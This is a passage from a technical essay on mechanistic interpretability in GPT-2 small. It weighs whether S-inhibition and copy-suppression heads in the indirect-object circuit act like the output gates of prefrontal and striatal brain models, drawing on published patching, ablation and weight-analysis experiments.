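Mary ends up with about 7.4 times as much attention as John whether the change closes John by lowering his score or opens Mary by raising hers. The two cases differ only in the attention on the other words, which increases when John's score falls and decreases when Mary's rises. The inhibition score doesn't capture this difference because it involves only the two names. The finding that attention moves from John to Mary is therefore compatible with a mechanism that can only close.

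Attention withdrawn from John also doesn't have to go to Mary. It could go to "When" instead, because a head with nothing useful to move normally attends to the first token of the text, as *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) notes. The attention goes to Mary because her key already matches the name movers' queries well, and the S-inhibition heads may contribute nothing to that match.

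S-inhibition heads therefore look more like the brain models' NoGo units than their Go units. The role-swapping experiment doesn't show otherwise, since the altered signal might have suppressed attention to Mary and left John as the best remaining match.

Merullo and colleagues found a possible counterpart to the Go units, L8H3, when they searched the model's weights for other heads that could influence L9H9's attention. L8H3 tends to attend to words that would plausibly continue the text. In a test with 84 pairs of verbs and nouns, it attended much more strongly to "pork" after "eating" than after "drinking". It fails the test for copying words and doesn't act like an inhibition head on the sentences about Mary and John. When the researchers strengthened its signal, L9H9 attended slightly more on average to the word that L8H3 had attended to, but the results varied between examples. They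 are cautious about this head, and it is too early to say that GPT-2 has separate signals for opening and closing.

### The controller and the gate

The main difficulty for the argument is that the name never passes through the S-inhibition heads. When Merullo and colleagues repeated the copying test, L9H9 scored 100% and the inhibition heads scored 0%. The name movers bring Mary's name from her position to the end of the sentence. If a gate is what an item passes through, the name movers' attention is the better candidate, and the S-inhibition heads control that attention.

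The brain models have a similar division, since the Go and NoGo units never hold the item and only influence whether its route is open. The parts could be matched as follows.

| Function | Brain models | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the items | Maintenance layer of the prefrontal cortex | Residual stream at "Mary" and the first "John" |
| Controlling access | Go and NoGo units in the striatum | S-inhibition heads |
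| Opening or closing the route | Thalamus | Match between the name movers' queries and the keys |
| Passing the item on | Output layer of the prefrontal cortex | What the name movers write at "to" |

Neuroscientists use "output gating" for the whole arrangement, so the S-inhibition heads can be part of it even though they don't carry names. In the small transformers, too, separate heads supply the query's content and read the stored symbol. Still, it would be more accurate to call the S-inhibition heads the controller of an output gate than the gate itself. The name movers couldn't be the whole gate either, because without the controller they copy names largely regardless of which one is right.

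The comparison with the brain helps to explain why damaging the S-inhibition heads and damaging the name movers have such different effects. Without a controller, reading should continue but no longer be directed at the right target. This is roughly what happens when Wang and colleagues remove the S-inhibition heads' influence. The name movers still attend to names, but much more of their attention goes to the wrong one. Without the route itself, no information should get through. Yet removing all three name movers barely lowers the logit difference, because the backup heads also favour Mary.

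The control signal therefore seems to be available to any later head that reads the residual stream at "to", whereas each stripe in Frank and Badre's model has its own gating units. The negative name movers also attend to Mary, so the same signal probably guides them too. If so, it directs attention to Mary both in heads that raise her score and in heads that lower it, which has no obvious equivalent in the brain models.

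The two systems also differ in how many items they can let through. Some trials in the imaging study by Chatham and colleagues required people to use both remembered items, so both gates had to open. A single attention head can't give full weight to two words because its weights share a fixed total. Rival stripes in Frank and Badre's model also compete, but they don't share a fixed total. GPT-2 could get around the limit on a single head by having different heads attend to different words.

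Unlike GPT-2, the brain can also keep an item in memory and open its gate later, once it becomes clear what the task requires. GPT-2 goes through its layers only once for each token it predicts, so a signal that forms after layer 8 comes too late for the S-inhibition heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, suggests that this happens in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. On a task about coloured objects, its inhibition heads didn't consistently attend to the right colours, perhaps because information about which object the question concerned wasn't ready in time. The researchers present this explanation as speculation and propose that a model with a second pass might solve the problem.

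How much the S-inhibition heads control by themselves is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues searched for the earlier heads that influence them and found that the values at the second "John" mattered most. No earlier head had a significant effect through the S-inhibition heads' queries. The information about which name to avoid is therefore already at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads move it to where the name movers can use it. In GPT-2, the weighing that Go and NoGo units do in the brain models seems to happen mostly before the S-inhibition heads act. The S-inhibition heads' own contribution is attending to the second "John" rather than another word, and Wang and colleagues say they don't understand how that attention pattern arises.

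## The case that S-inhibition heads send a message rather than operate a gate

If other heads have already determined which name to avoid, the S-inhibition heads may only deliver the result. On this view, they write at the final "to" which name the text repeated and where it appeared, and later heads use this information. Researchers who study these heads mostly describe them this way. Wang and colleagues describe heads that communicate through pointers, passing on the location of a piece of information instead of copying it. Merullo and colleagues describe a communication channel between layers.

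### A position signal and a token signal

A message that steers the name movers away from "John" could contain the name, its position in the sentence, or both. In 2022, Wang and colleagues separated these two signals in GPT-2 small. A token signal would make the name movers avoid the word "John" wherever it occurs, while a position signal would make them avoid the place where "John" first appeared, whatever name is there.

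The experimenters ran the model on sentences altered to change one or both signals, took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. The table gives an example of each kind of sentence and the resulting logit difference between Mary and John.

| Sentence that supplies the heads' outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Formula |
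|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Tom … Tom gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | original | reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John gave | reversed | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Tom and Anna … Tom gave | reversed | unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | reversed | reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

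The last column comes from a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. S_tok takes the same values for the token signal, plus 0 when the token is an unrelated name. Position contributes about 70% of the combined effect. Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer John, while reversing the token signal alone only weakens its preference for Mary.

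Wang and colleagues report that the formula's mean error is 7% of the original logit difference. The formula's prediction is too low in all six cases, and adding a constant of about 0.28 would remove most of the error. The constant would represent a small preference for Mary that does not come from the S-inhibition heads. It is close to the 0.24 that remains in the isolated circuit after these heads are removed.

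Together, the two signals also account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to Mary and to the first John, which is good evidence that the message contains nothing else that affects the choice, at least on average. However, "position signal" is a label for whatever changes when the names trade places, and Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what that is. When they took the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after), so the signal does not depend on how far into the text John appears. They expect it to encode the distance between the two Johns. But the longer opening also left the order of the names unchanged, so the signal could equally well encode "the second name".

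Most of the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Reversing the position information in their outputs lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by reversing it in the S-inhibition heads' outputs. Changing only the repeated name had less than 8% of that effect. The name must reach the S-inhibition heads by another route, presumably directly from the second "John", which they attend to.

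### A narrow channel between the heads

Merullo and colleagues looked for the message in the model's weights. They began with a composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed as a measure of how strongly one head's output feeds into another. If W₁ is the matrix that writes and W₂ the matrix that reads, the score is

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if W₁ writes mostly in directions that W₂ picks up. For whole heads in GPT-2 small it was too noisy to use, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones.

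The signal became clear after a singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one direction in the input and writes along one direction in the output, with strength sᵢ. Merullo and colleagues removed parts of this kind to weaken L9H9's preference for Mary. The one they removed from L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head.

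Such a component writes along a single line, so an experimenter can replace the head's whole output with a chosen point on that line. Merullo and colleagues did this for L8H10 on 200 sentences, half with Mary first and half with John first. Points on one side made L9H9 avoid the first name, and points on the other made it avoid the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The inserted vector contained no information about either name, so it acted as a pure position signal. Neither components without a strong match to L9H9 nor randomly chosen heads had this effect.

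Merullo and colleagues found that the heads are also active outside these test sentences, on web text, mainly in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, the heads attend to the items already mentioned.

### Recalling the missing item from a list

This led Merullo and colleagues to a task with more than two candidates, which they called the laundry list. The first sentence of each prompt names several things to buy, the second repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. For instance, a prompt might list a pencil, a cup and a leash, then mention buying the leash and the pencil. They generated 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20 objects. GPT-2 small got worse as the lists grew, and it tended to predict the last object whether or not that was right.

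The S-inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as the message view would predict. One component of one head could no longer direct L9H9 to every object, only to the first or the last, but three components together could direct it to any of them. The experimenters set each of the three to values between −100 and 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which object L9H9 attended to most for each combination. The resulting space split into regions, one for each position in the list. With 9 or 10 objects, the regions became small and started to break up.

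When the experimenters set the components to the region for the correct object, accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists it reached about 51%, which is roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-object lists.

Merullo and colleagues chose the region from the position of the right answer, so the edit gave the model part of the solution. The gain shows that L9H9 can follow a position signal to one item among several, and that the model often fails to produce the right signal by itself. A poor choice of signal can't be the only problem, because the model still failed on about half the eight-object lists. They think the crowded space limits how many items the model can tell apart.

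### When patching a direction misleads

Steering a model along a chosen direction can change its answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden values and combines them into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input, and h₃ alone determines the output. The first value, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second, h₂, would affect it but is always zero.

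If we now run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activity from x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This output suggests that the patch has found where the network stores x, but h₃ still holds the old value. The direction correlates with the input because of h₁ and affects the output because of h₂, a dormant pathway.

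The MLP layers in GPT-2 small have plenty of room for this. Each has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the order of the two names at the final "to" in layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They searched both the residual stream and the MLP layer, which seems to contribute little to this task.

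They then removed the part of each direction that should have no effect on later processing. For the MLP layer, this is the part that its output weights map to zero, and for the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. A faithful direction should keep its effect without it. In the table, a fall of 100% means the preference for Mary is gone on average, and a larger fall means the model on average prefers John.

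| What the experimenters patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 127.5% | 63.1% |

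The MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the layer has learned. The S-inhibition heads write along the residual stream direction, which is also close to the direction to which the name movers' choice between the names is most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

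The result also agrees with the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues. Reversing only the position signal lowered their logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, a fall of 128%, close to the 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

The warning therefore strengthens the evidence for the position signal. Merullo and colleagues' edit reversed only 35% of answers, against 74.8% for the best single direction, and the baseline is a patch of the whole MLP layer, which is a low bar. A one-dimensional position signal can thus create a preference for John more often than their edit suggested, although the best direction combines what several heads write.

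### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" for these effects, which they attribute to how networks spread information over many dimensions. They also argue that the test can wrongly reject a good direction. In the tiny network, patching along h₃ gives the correct output of 5, but it gives only 1.8 if one first removes the part of that direction that does not affect the output.

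This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 1.8 comes from patching with what remains of the direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one. Rescaling the remainder to length one brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled this way, so a network with a single output is too simple for this test to separate good directions from bad ones.

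Wu and colleagues' objection to the measure is stronger. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still gives the same answer. They therefore count reversed answers, and they read the 4.2% for the MLP layer as a failure to find anything, which would mean nobody should have mistaken the direction for a real one. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it cannot reverse the answer alone.

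When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, they reversed about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% by intervening on the MLP layer. Both sides therefore agree on where the position signal is, and disagree mainly about what to call the MLP result.

Wu and colleagues also found that no single head in layer 8 could reverse the answers. L8H6 and L8H10 together reversed fewer than 20%, and only larger groups came near the full effect. This is consistent with many heads writing the message jointly.

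A second finding is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the S-inhibition heads fetch the position signal from the second "John". Wu and colleagues found almost no position signal at any word before the final "to". The information may take a different form at those earlier words. If it encodes the distance between the two Johns, which varies from sentence to sentence, a search for a single "first or second" direction could miss it. The S-inhibition heads would then convert the information as well as carry it, but neither group tested this.

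### Position and name as separate features

Another way to read the message is to split the model's activity into features, directions that each stand for one property of the text. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) labelled each sentence with the indirect object, the subject and the order of the names, and computed features for these properties. The features reproduced GPT-2 small's activity well enough for the model to do the task, and editing them changed its behaviour in the expected way.

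Many parts of the circuit carried both the subject's name and the order of the names, which matches the token and position signals. The queries of the name mover L10H0 carried both of these and Mary's name, probably because two name movers in layer 9 have already written "Mary" at the final "to". If so, L10H0 may find Mary partly by matching her name, rather than only by avoiding John.

These features depend on a researcher's choice of labels. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activity from a few features at a time, avoid that choice. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies them to attention layers. In Makelov and colleagues' comparison, the autoencoders found interpretable features for the Mary and John task, but these controlled the model less well than the labelled features did. The autoencoders sometimes learned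 only the stronger of two properties, even when it was only slightly stronger, and sometimes split a two-way property into many features with no clear meaning. Finding a position feature but no name feature with an autoencoder is therefore poor evidence that the token signal is missing.

### Whether a message can also control a gate

A gate needs a control signal, which is a kind of message, as in the small transformers that learned to gate. So the finding that S-inhibition heads send a message doesn't count against gating. It would if later heads used the signal for something other than choosing what to read, or if the signal could not single out one item.

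Several heads use the S-inhibition signal. Makelov and colleagues suggest that their direction in the residual stream works so well because it reaches the backup name movers as well as the three main ones. In all of these heads, the signal helps determine where the head attends, and there is little evidence that it has other uses. The one known exception is the S-inhibition heads' small direct effect on the logits.

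This may partly reflect what researchers have measured. Nearly all these experiments tracked either the attention of known name movers or the preference between two names, and neither would reveal an unrelated use. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, which follows such signals from head to head in GPT-2 small, confirms that the signals directly affect the heads that receive them. It also finds that later processing can noticeably alter the effect of an edit on the model's performance, so a change in attention does not always reliably predict the change in the answer.

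The evidence for selective control is better, but most of it concerns the heads that receive the signal. The signal can direct L9H9 to either of two names, or to one of several objects in a list. The researchers chose the signal in those experiments, and selection is less reliable when the model produces its own.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on texts that repeat both names, for example by adding a sentence about Mary's day before the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred John in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate only 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. With both names repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Their message therefore seems closer to "this name has occurred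 before" than to "this person is the giver".

The S-inhibition heads also differ from the gate in the small transformers, which looked up items purely by register, because they send a token signal. In GPT-2 small, about 30% of their effect depends on which name they pass on. The position signal could control a gate in Soni and colleagues' strict sense, which selects items regardless of their content, but the token signal doesn't fit that description because it works by content. The message description covers both signals.

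## The case that copy-suppression heads block a word on its way to the output

S-inhibition heads act before the name movers have copied a name. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, act mostly afterwards, when a name is already a strong candidate for the next word. If an output gate is whatever determines which candidates the model outputs, the negative name movers are better placed to be one than the S-inhibition heads. But in the sentence about Mary and John, they suppress the right answer.

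### Two heads that lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that both heads copy names in reverse, scoring 98% on the copying test with its sign flipped, compared with 12% for an average head.

The two heads partly duplicate each other. In the isolated circuit, the logit difference between Mary and John is about 3.10. Removing L11H10 alone raises it only to 3.13, and removing L10H7 alone raises it to 3.27, but removing both raises it to 4.07. Together, the heads therefore reduce the odds of Mary over John from about 59 to 1 to about 22 to 1, which still leaves Mary as the much more likely answer.

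Training adjusts a model to predict the next word better, so a component that reliably lowers the right word's score needs an explanation. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that the heads help the model to hedge, but they recorded two clues. When they removed the three name movers, the negative name movers lowered the score of "Mary" by less, and one of them, L10H7, began to raise it. On random tokens repeated in the same order, the heads lowered the score of the token due next, so their effect is not limited to names.

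### From an early prediction to a lower score

McDougall and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023 and published a revised version in 2024. They argue that L10H7 does one general thing across all kinds of text, which they call copy suppression, and that lowering Mary's logit is a side effect of it. Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and war". When the model has read as far as "and", three things happen:

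1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", largely because "love" has already appeared.
2. L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love".
3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Lowering one word's logit can be enough to change the prediction. Suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 50%, "war" 20% and all other words 30%. If the logit of "love" falls by 2, its probability drops to about 12% and the probability of "war" rises to about 35%, even though the logit of "war" hasn't changed.

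The same steps occur in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers predict "Mary", which appeared earlier, so L10H7 attends to that earlier "Mary" and lowers the word's logit, although here the repeated word is correct.

To see whether this is typical, McDougall and colleagues turned to OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They measured the model's loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and looked for the places where removing L10H7 increased it the most. The top 5% of these places accounted for half of the head's total benefit. From this group they drew a sample, and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

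- A word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7.
- That word was one of the two to which L10H7 attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered the most.

Eighty percent of the sample met all three. In one text about passwords, for instance, the model was about to write "Adobe Adobe" where the text continued "Adobe passwords". In another, it was about to repeat "Beijing" where the next word was "Northeastern".

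The first condition depends on the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding vectors to get a rough estimate of what the model would predict if it ended there. The sample also comes from the cases where the head helps most, so the 80% is weak evidence of what the head does elsewhere.

### The mechanism in the weights

An attention head's weights are the same for every text, so checking them does not depend on a choice of examples. McDougall and colleagues examined L10H7's OV and QK circuits separately for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

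For the OV circuit, they asked what L10H7 would do to the logits if it attended to a single token and nothing else:

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

W_E holds a vector for each token, and MLP₀ is the first MLP layer. Later layers mostly use MLP₀'s output to identify a word, and deleting the original token vectors after this layer lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. W_OV is the head's OV circuit, and W_U holds the unembedding vectors. The result is a very large table in which each column lists how attending to one token changes all the logits.

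If L10H7 suppresses the tokens it attends to, each token's own entry should be the most negative in its column. That entry was among the ten most negative for 84.70% of tokens and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. The pattern is nearly as strong in real text, where a word that received more than 10% of L10H7's attention was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

The QK circuit should tell us what makes L10H7 attend to a word in the first place. McDougall and colleagues built a query from a token's unembedding vector, which stands for a prediction of that token, and compared it with the key of every token in the vocabulary:

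W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was that of the predicted token, so a prediction of "love" makes L10H7 attend to "love".

A head that attends to earlier copies of the *current* word might also pass this test, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them as predictions. To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues repeated the comparison with queries that stood for the word itself instead of a prediction of it. The matching key then fell from first place to a median rank of about 78, so L10H7 responds to the word the model is about to write rather than the word it has just read. L3H0, one of the duplicate-token heads that detect the second "John", showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for the word itself and about 1,900 for a prediction.

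The weights also connect L10H7 to the heads that trigger it on the sentence about Mary and John. For each of 141 names, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 would write when copying the name, and used that output as L10H7's query. In the median case, L10H7 attended more to the copied name than to any of the other 140.

McDougall and colleagues confirmed the connection by replacing only the input that the negative name movers get from the name movers, using a sentence with three unrelated names. L10H7 then attended almost equally to Mary and the first John, with an average difference of 0.08 in its attention weights, and for L11H10 the difference was 0.0006. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) broke GPT-2's weights into smaller components and traced part of what the S-inhibition head L8H6 writes to both the name movers and the negative name movers. But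 the S-inhibition signal was still in the residual stream during McDougall and colleagues' experiment, and L10H7 hardly preferred Mary any more. The S-inhibition heads therefore seem to influence L10H7 mainly by determining which name the name movers copy.

### How much of the head copy suppression explains

A head could pass all these tests even if it mostly did something else. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of the head's effect remained. They call this method copy suppression-preserving ablation, and it has two parts.

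One cut applies to what the head writes. The output at a given position is a sum of vectors, one for each earlier word S. If v_S is the vector that comes from S, and û_S is the unembedding vector of S scaled to length one, the ablation replaces v_S with

min(0, v_S · û_S) û_S

This keeps only the part that lowers the logit of S. It removes any increase in the logit of S, and it removes any effect on other words except where their unembedding vectors overlap with that of S.

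The other cut restricts where the head attends. For each position, the researchers ranked the earlier words by how strongly the model was already predicting them, kept the contributions of the top 5%, and replaced the rest with averages. In "All's fair in love and", this keeps the contribution from "love" and replaces those from words like "in".

To score the result, they compared the model's predictions before and after, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

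D(π ‖ π′) = Σₜ π(t) log [π(t) / π′(t)]

Here π(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, and π′(t) is the probability after the ablation. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_MA is the average divergence when the head's direct effect on the logits is replaced by its mean. A score of 100% would mean that keeping only copy suppression did not change the predictions, and 0% would mean that it changed them as much as replacing the direct effect with its mean. The table lists this score and several variants.

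| What remains of L10H7 | Measure | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Only suppression of the attended word | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only attention to strongly predicted words | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both cuts together | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both cuts, in the 1% of cases where the head matters most | KL divergence | 88.1% |
| Both cuts together | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both cuts together | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
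| Attention based only on the predicted word's unembedding vector | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and corrections for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

The headline figure of 76.9% is high for an account of a whole component on ordinary text. However, McDougall and colleagues also applied the two cuts to the other heads in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest, but many of the others scored above 50%. A score of 50% is therefore not evidence that a head does copy suppression, and the gap between L10H7 and the other heads is smaller than a reader would guess from the 76.9% alone.

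The share recovered also depends heavily on how the change in loss is measured. In the average change, cases where the head helps and cases where it hurts cancel out. The absolute change counts both, and copy suppression recovers only 45% of it. One reason is that the ablation discards words with a low predicted probability. When the correct word is unlikely, a slight change in its probability can change the loss noticeably while barely changing the KL divergence. When McDougall and colleagues looked only at the 1% of cases with the largest changes in loss, the share recovered rose to 73.3%. Copy suppression therefore describes L10H7 much better where the head has a large effect than in the many places where its effect is small.

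L10H7 helped on average, but it was harmful almost as often as it was helpful. This doesn't set it apart from other late heads, most of which are harmful in more than a quarter of cases.

### Related words and function words

L10H7 sometimes suppresses another token more than the one it attends to. In 42% of the pairs that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token ranked second to tenth among the most suppressed tokens. In 90% of these pairs, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one. It might differ in capitalisation, in being singular or plural, or in having a space before it, or it might share the same root or be a fragment of the same word.

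For example, L10H7 suppressed "prison" when it attended to "prisons", and "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap". GPT-2 splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley" when no space comes before it. In that case, the head attended to "keley" and suppressed the whole word.

Related words tend to have similar vectors, so some spillover is unavoidable. But the average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.520 (identical directions would score 1), which McDougall and colleagues consider too low to be the full explanation. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better name. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a similar spread, in which attention layers handling the negation of "Europe" also suppressed "Europeans" and "european". That suppression occurs in middle layers and involves a negated word instead of a predicted repeat, so the result does not re-test L10H7.

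Function words are the main exception. The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least include "of", "that", "their", "the", "in" and "to". Ordinary sentences need to repeat these words, so suppressing them would often make the model's predictions worse, but the weights alone don't show whether that is why the head suppresses them less.

The spread of suppression to related forms of a word suggests that L10H7 blocks something closer to a concept than a string of letters, as a gate on the contents of memory should. But the exception for function words counts against the comparison with a gate, because it depends on the word itself, and a gate that selects items by role should treat "the" like any other item in the same role.

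### What else affects the head's attention

The query is the least settled part of the account. In the table, restricting L10H7 to strongly predicted words keeps 95.2% of its effect, but computing its attention from the predicted words alone keeps only 25%. These two results seem to contradict each other.

The first experiment lets L10H7 compute its attention as usual, then discards what came from words the model was not predicting. It shows that the head's effect comes almost entirely from predicted words, though the filter is fairly loose, since the top 5% of a 1,000-token text is 50 tokens. The second experiment recalculates the attention, using for each earlier word only the part of the residual stream that lies along that word's unembedding vector. If the head responded only to the prediction, this should have worked nearly as well as the first.

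McDougall and colleagues found that the recalculation often missed proper nouns and similar words. They added the unembedding vectors of related forms and fitted a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary, testing the fit on separate text. The score rose to 61%. Of the 6,000 cases they checked, 57 still had a large error, and in 39 of these the head attended most strongly to a capitalised word. They concluded that the method was probably failing to detect copy suppression in these cases, not that L10H7 was doing something unrelated.

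Something in the query besides the predicted word's unembedding vector must therefore matter. McDougall and colleagues call it the perpendicular component because it is what remains after they remove the part along that vector. They don't know what it represents. In the sentence about Mary and John, it contributed slightly more than the prediction to L10H7's preference for Mary over the first John. The name movers write both parts, and across texts, the perpendicular component tends to matter most where the prediction does. L10H7 probably doesn't, then, have a second, independent reason for attending to words.

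However, the prediction does have an effect by itself. McDougall and colleagues took the output of the name mover L9H9, kept only the part along Mary's unembedding vector, and added more of it to L10H7's query. L10H7 then attended more to Mary.

The explanation of the keys is also incomplete. In the cases where L10H7 was most useful, its attention to its two most-attended words averaged 0.21. This attention fell by a median of 0.09 when the researchers reduced each key to what the first MLP layer provides for that word, and by 0.06 when they passed the word through all the earlier layers without information from its neighbours. So L10H7 recognises a word partly by information added from its context, and nobody has identified that information.

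### The argument for an output gate

Neither McDougall and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues call L10H7 a gate, so the argument that it is one is a reconstruction from their measurements. In this argument, the stored items for L10H7 are the candidates for the next word, which earlier layers have already written to the residual stream at the last position. For the S-inhibition heads, the stored items are instead the names at their own positions in the sentence. In Frank and Badre's brain model, only what reaches the output layer can select a response. The counterpart of that selection in GPT-2 is turning logits into probabilities, and L10H7 acts just before that.

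L10H7's place in the model supports the view that it is an output gate. It is in the second-to-last layer, and most of its effect goes directly to the logits. Removing the direct path raised the model's loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while removing the indirect paths raised it by only 0.0016. About half of the smaller increase came through L11H10, the other negative name mover. S-inhibition heads work mainly through later heads, so L10H7 fits the name better if "output gate" means control at the output.

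L10H7 is also selective. It lowers the logits of the word it attends to and closely related words, whereas a component that made the model less certain in general would lower the logits of all likely words. After "All's fair in love and", it can lower the logit of "love" without lowering that of "war".

The suppression is also conditional. L10H7 attends strongly to "love" only when the model is about to repeat it, even though the word stays at the same place in the text. Causal evidence shows that L10H7 responds to what the copying heads have written. Replacing the name movers' output nearly eliminates its preference for Mary, and strengthening Mary's prediction increases it. Not every suppressing head can respond this way. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model, trained to sort lists, in which one head copies and another suppresses copying. The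 two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't respond to what the copying head has written.

Finally, the mechanism works for nearly the whole vocabulary and on ordinary web text. One could describe "about to be repeated" as a role that any word can fill. L10H7 should then suppress any noun that replaces "love" in that role, and should stop suppressing "love" if the text changes so that the model no longer expects it. On this description, L10H7 passes a version of the test that an output gate should depend on a word's role and not on its content.

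The case is respectable, but parts of it are weaker than they look. The ablation behind the 76.9% figure discards every increase in the attended word's logit, so the mechanism that McDougall and colleagues established for L10H7 can only close the gate. The closest match for L10H7 in the brain models, if there is one, is the NoGo units. L10H7 also closes the gate only partway, since "Mary" remains the model's answer even when both negative name movers are active.

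A more serious problem is that a gate should control access to a stored item without changing it, and L10H7 does only one of these, whichever item we consider. If the item is the word "love" at its original position, L10H7 leaves it unchanged but doesn't control access to it, because any other head can still read the word and copy it. If the item is the candidate at the last position, L10H7 does limit how much of it reaches the output, but it does so by writing a vector that cancels part of the candidate, so later components read a weaker one. The removal experiments on the isolated circuit are consistent with this. Removing L11H10 changes the logit difference by only 0.03 when L10H7 is in place, but by 0.80 when L10H7 is absent, which suggests that L10H7 normally leaves L11H10 little to suppress.

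### A predicted word instead of a role

The main objection is that the suppression needs no instruction or goal to trigger it. In gating theories, the signal that opens or closes a gate comes from the task. It was the colour of the box in Frank and Badre's model and the register in the small transformers. L10H7 instead responds to the word the model is about to write, and on the sentence about Mary and John, its effect is the opposite of what the task requires.

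In the small transformers, attention followed the register in the query, not the symbol. L10H7's attention depends on the content, so a query for "love" finds "love" and a query for "Mary" finds "Mary". Calling "about to be repeated" a role doesn't remove this difference, because a register identifies which item to fetch without specifying its content, while L10H7 needs the word itself before it can look it up.

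By layer 10, most of the model's layers have contributed to its prediction, so a head that reads the prediction also reads, indirectly, the task information behind it. A defender could cite this in reply, but it leads to the wrong behaviour for a gate. When the context supports repeating a word, earlier layers predict it, and L10H7 suppresses it because they do. For example, the name movers promote "Mary" because it is the right answer, and this makes L10H7 attend to it.

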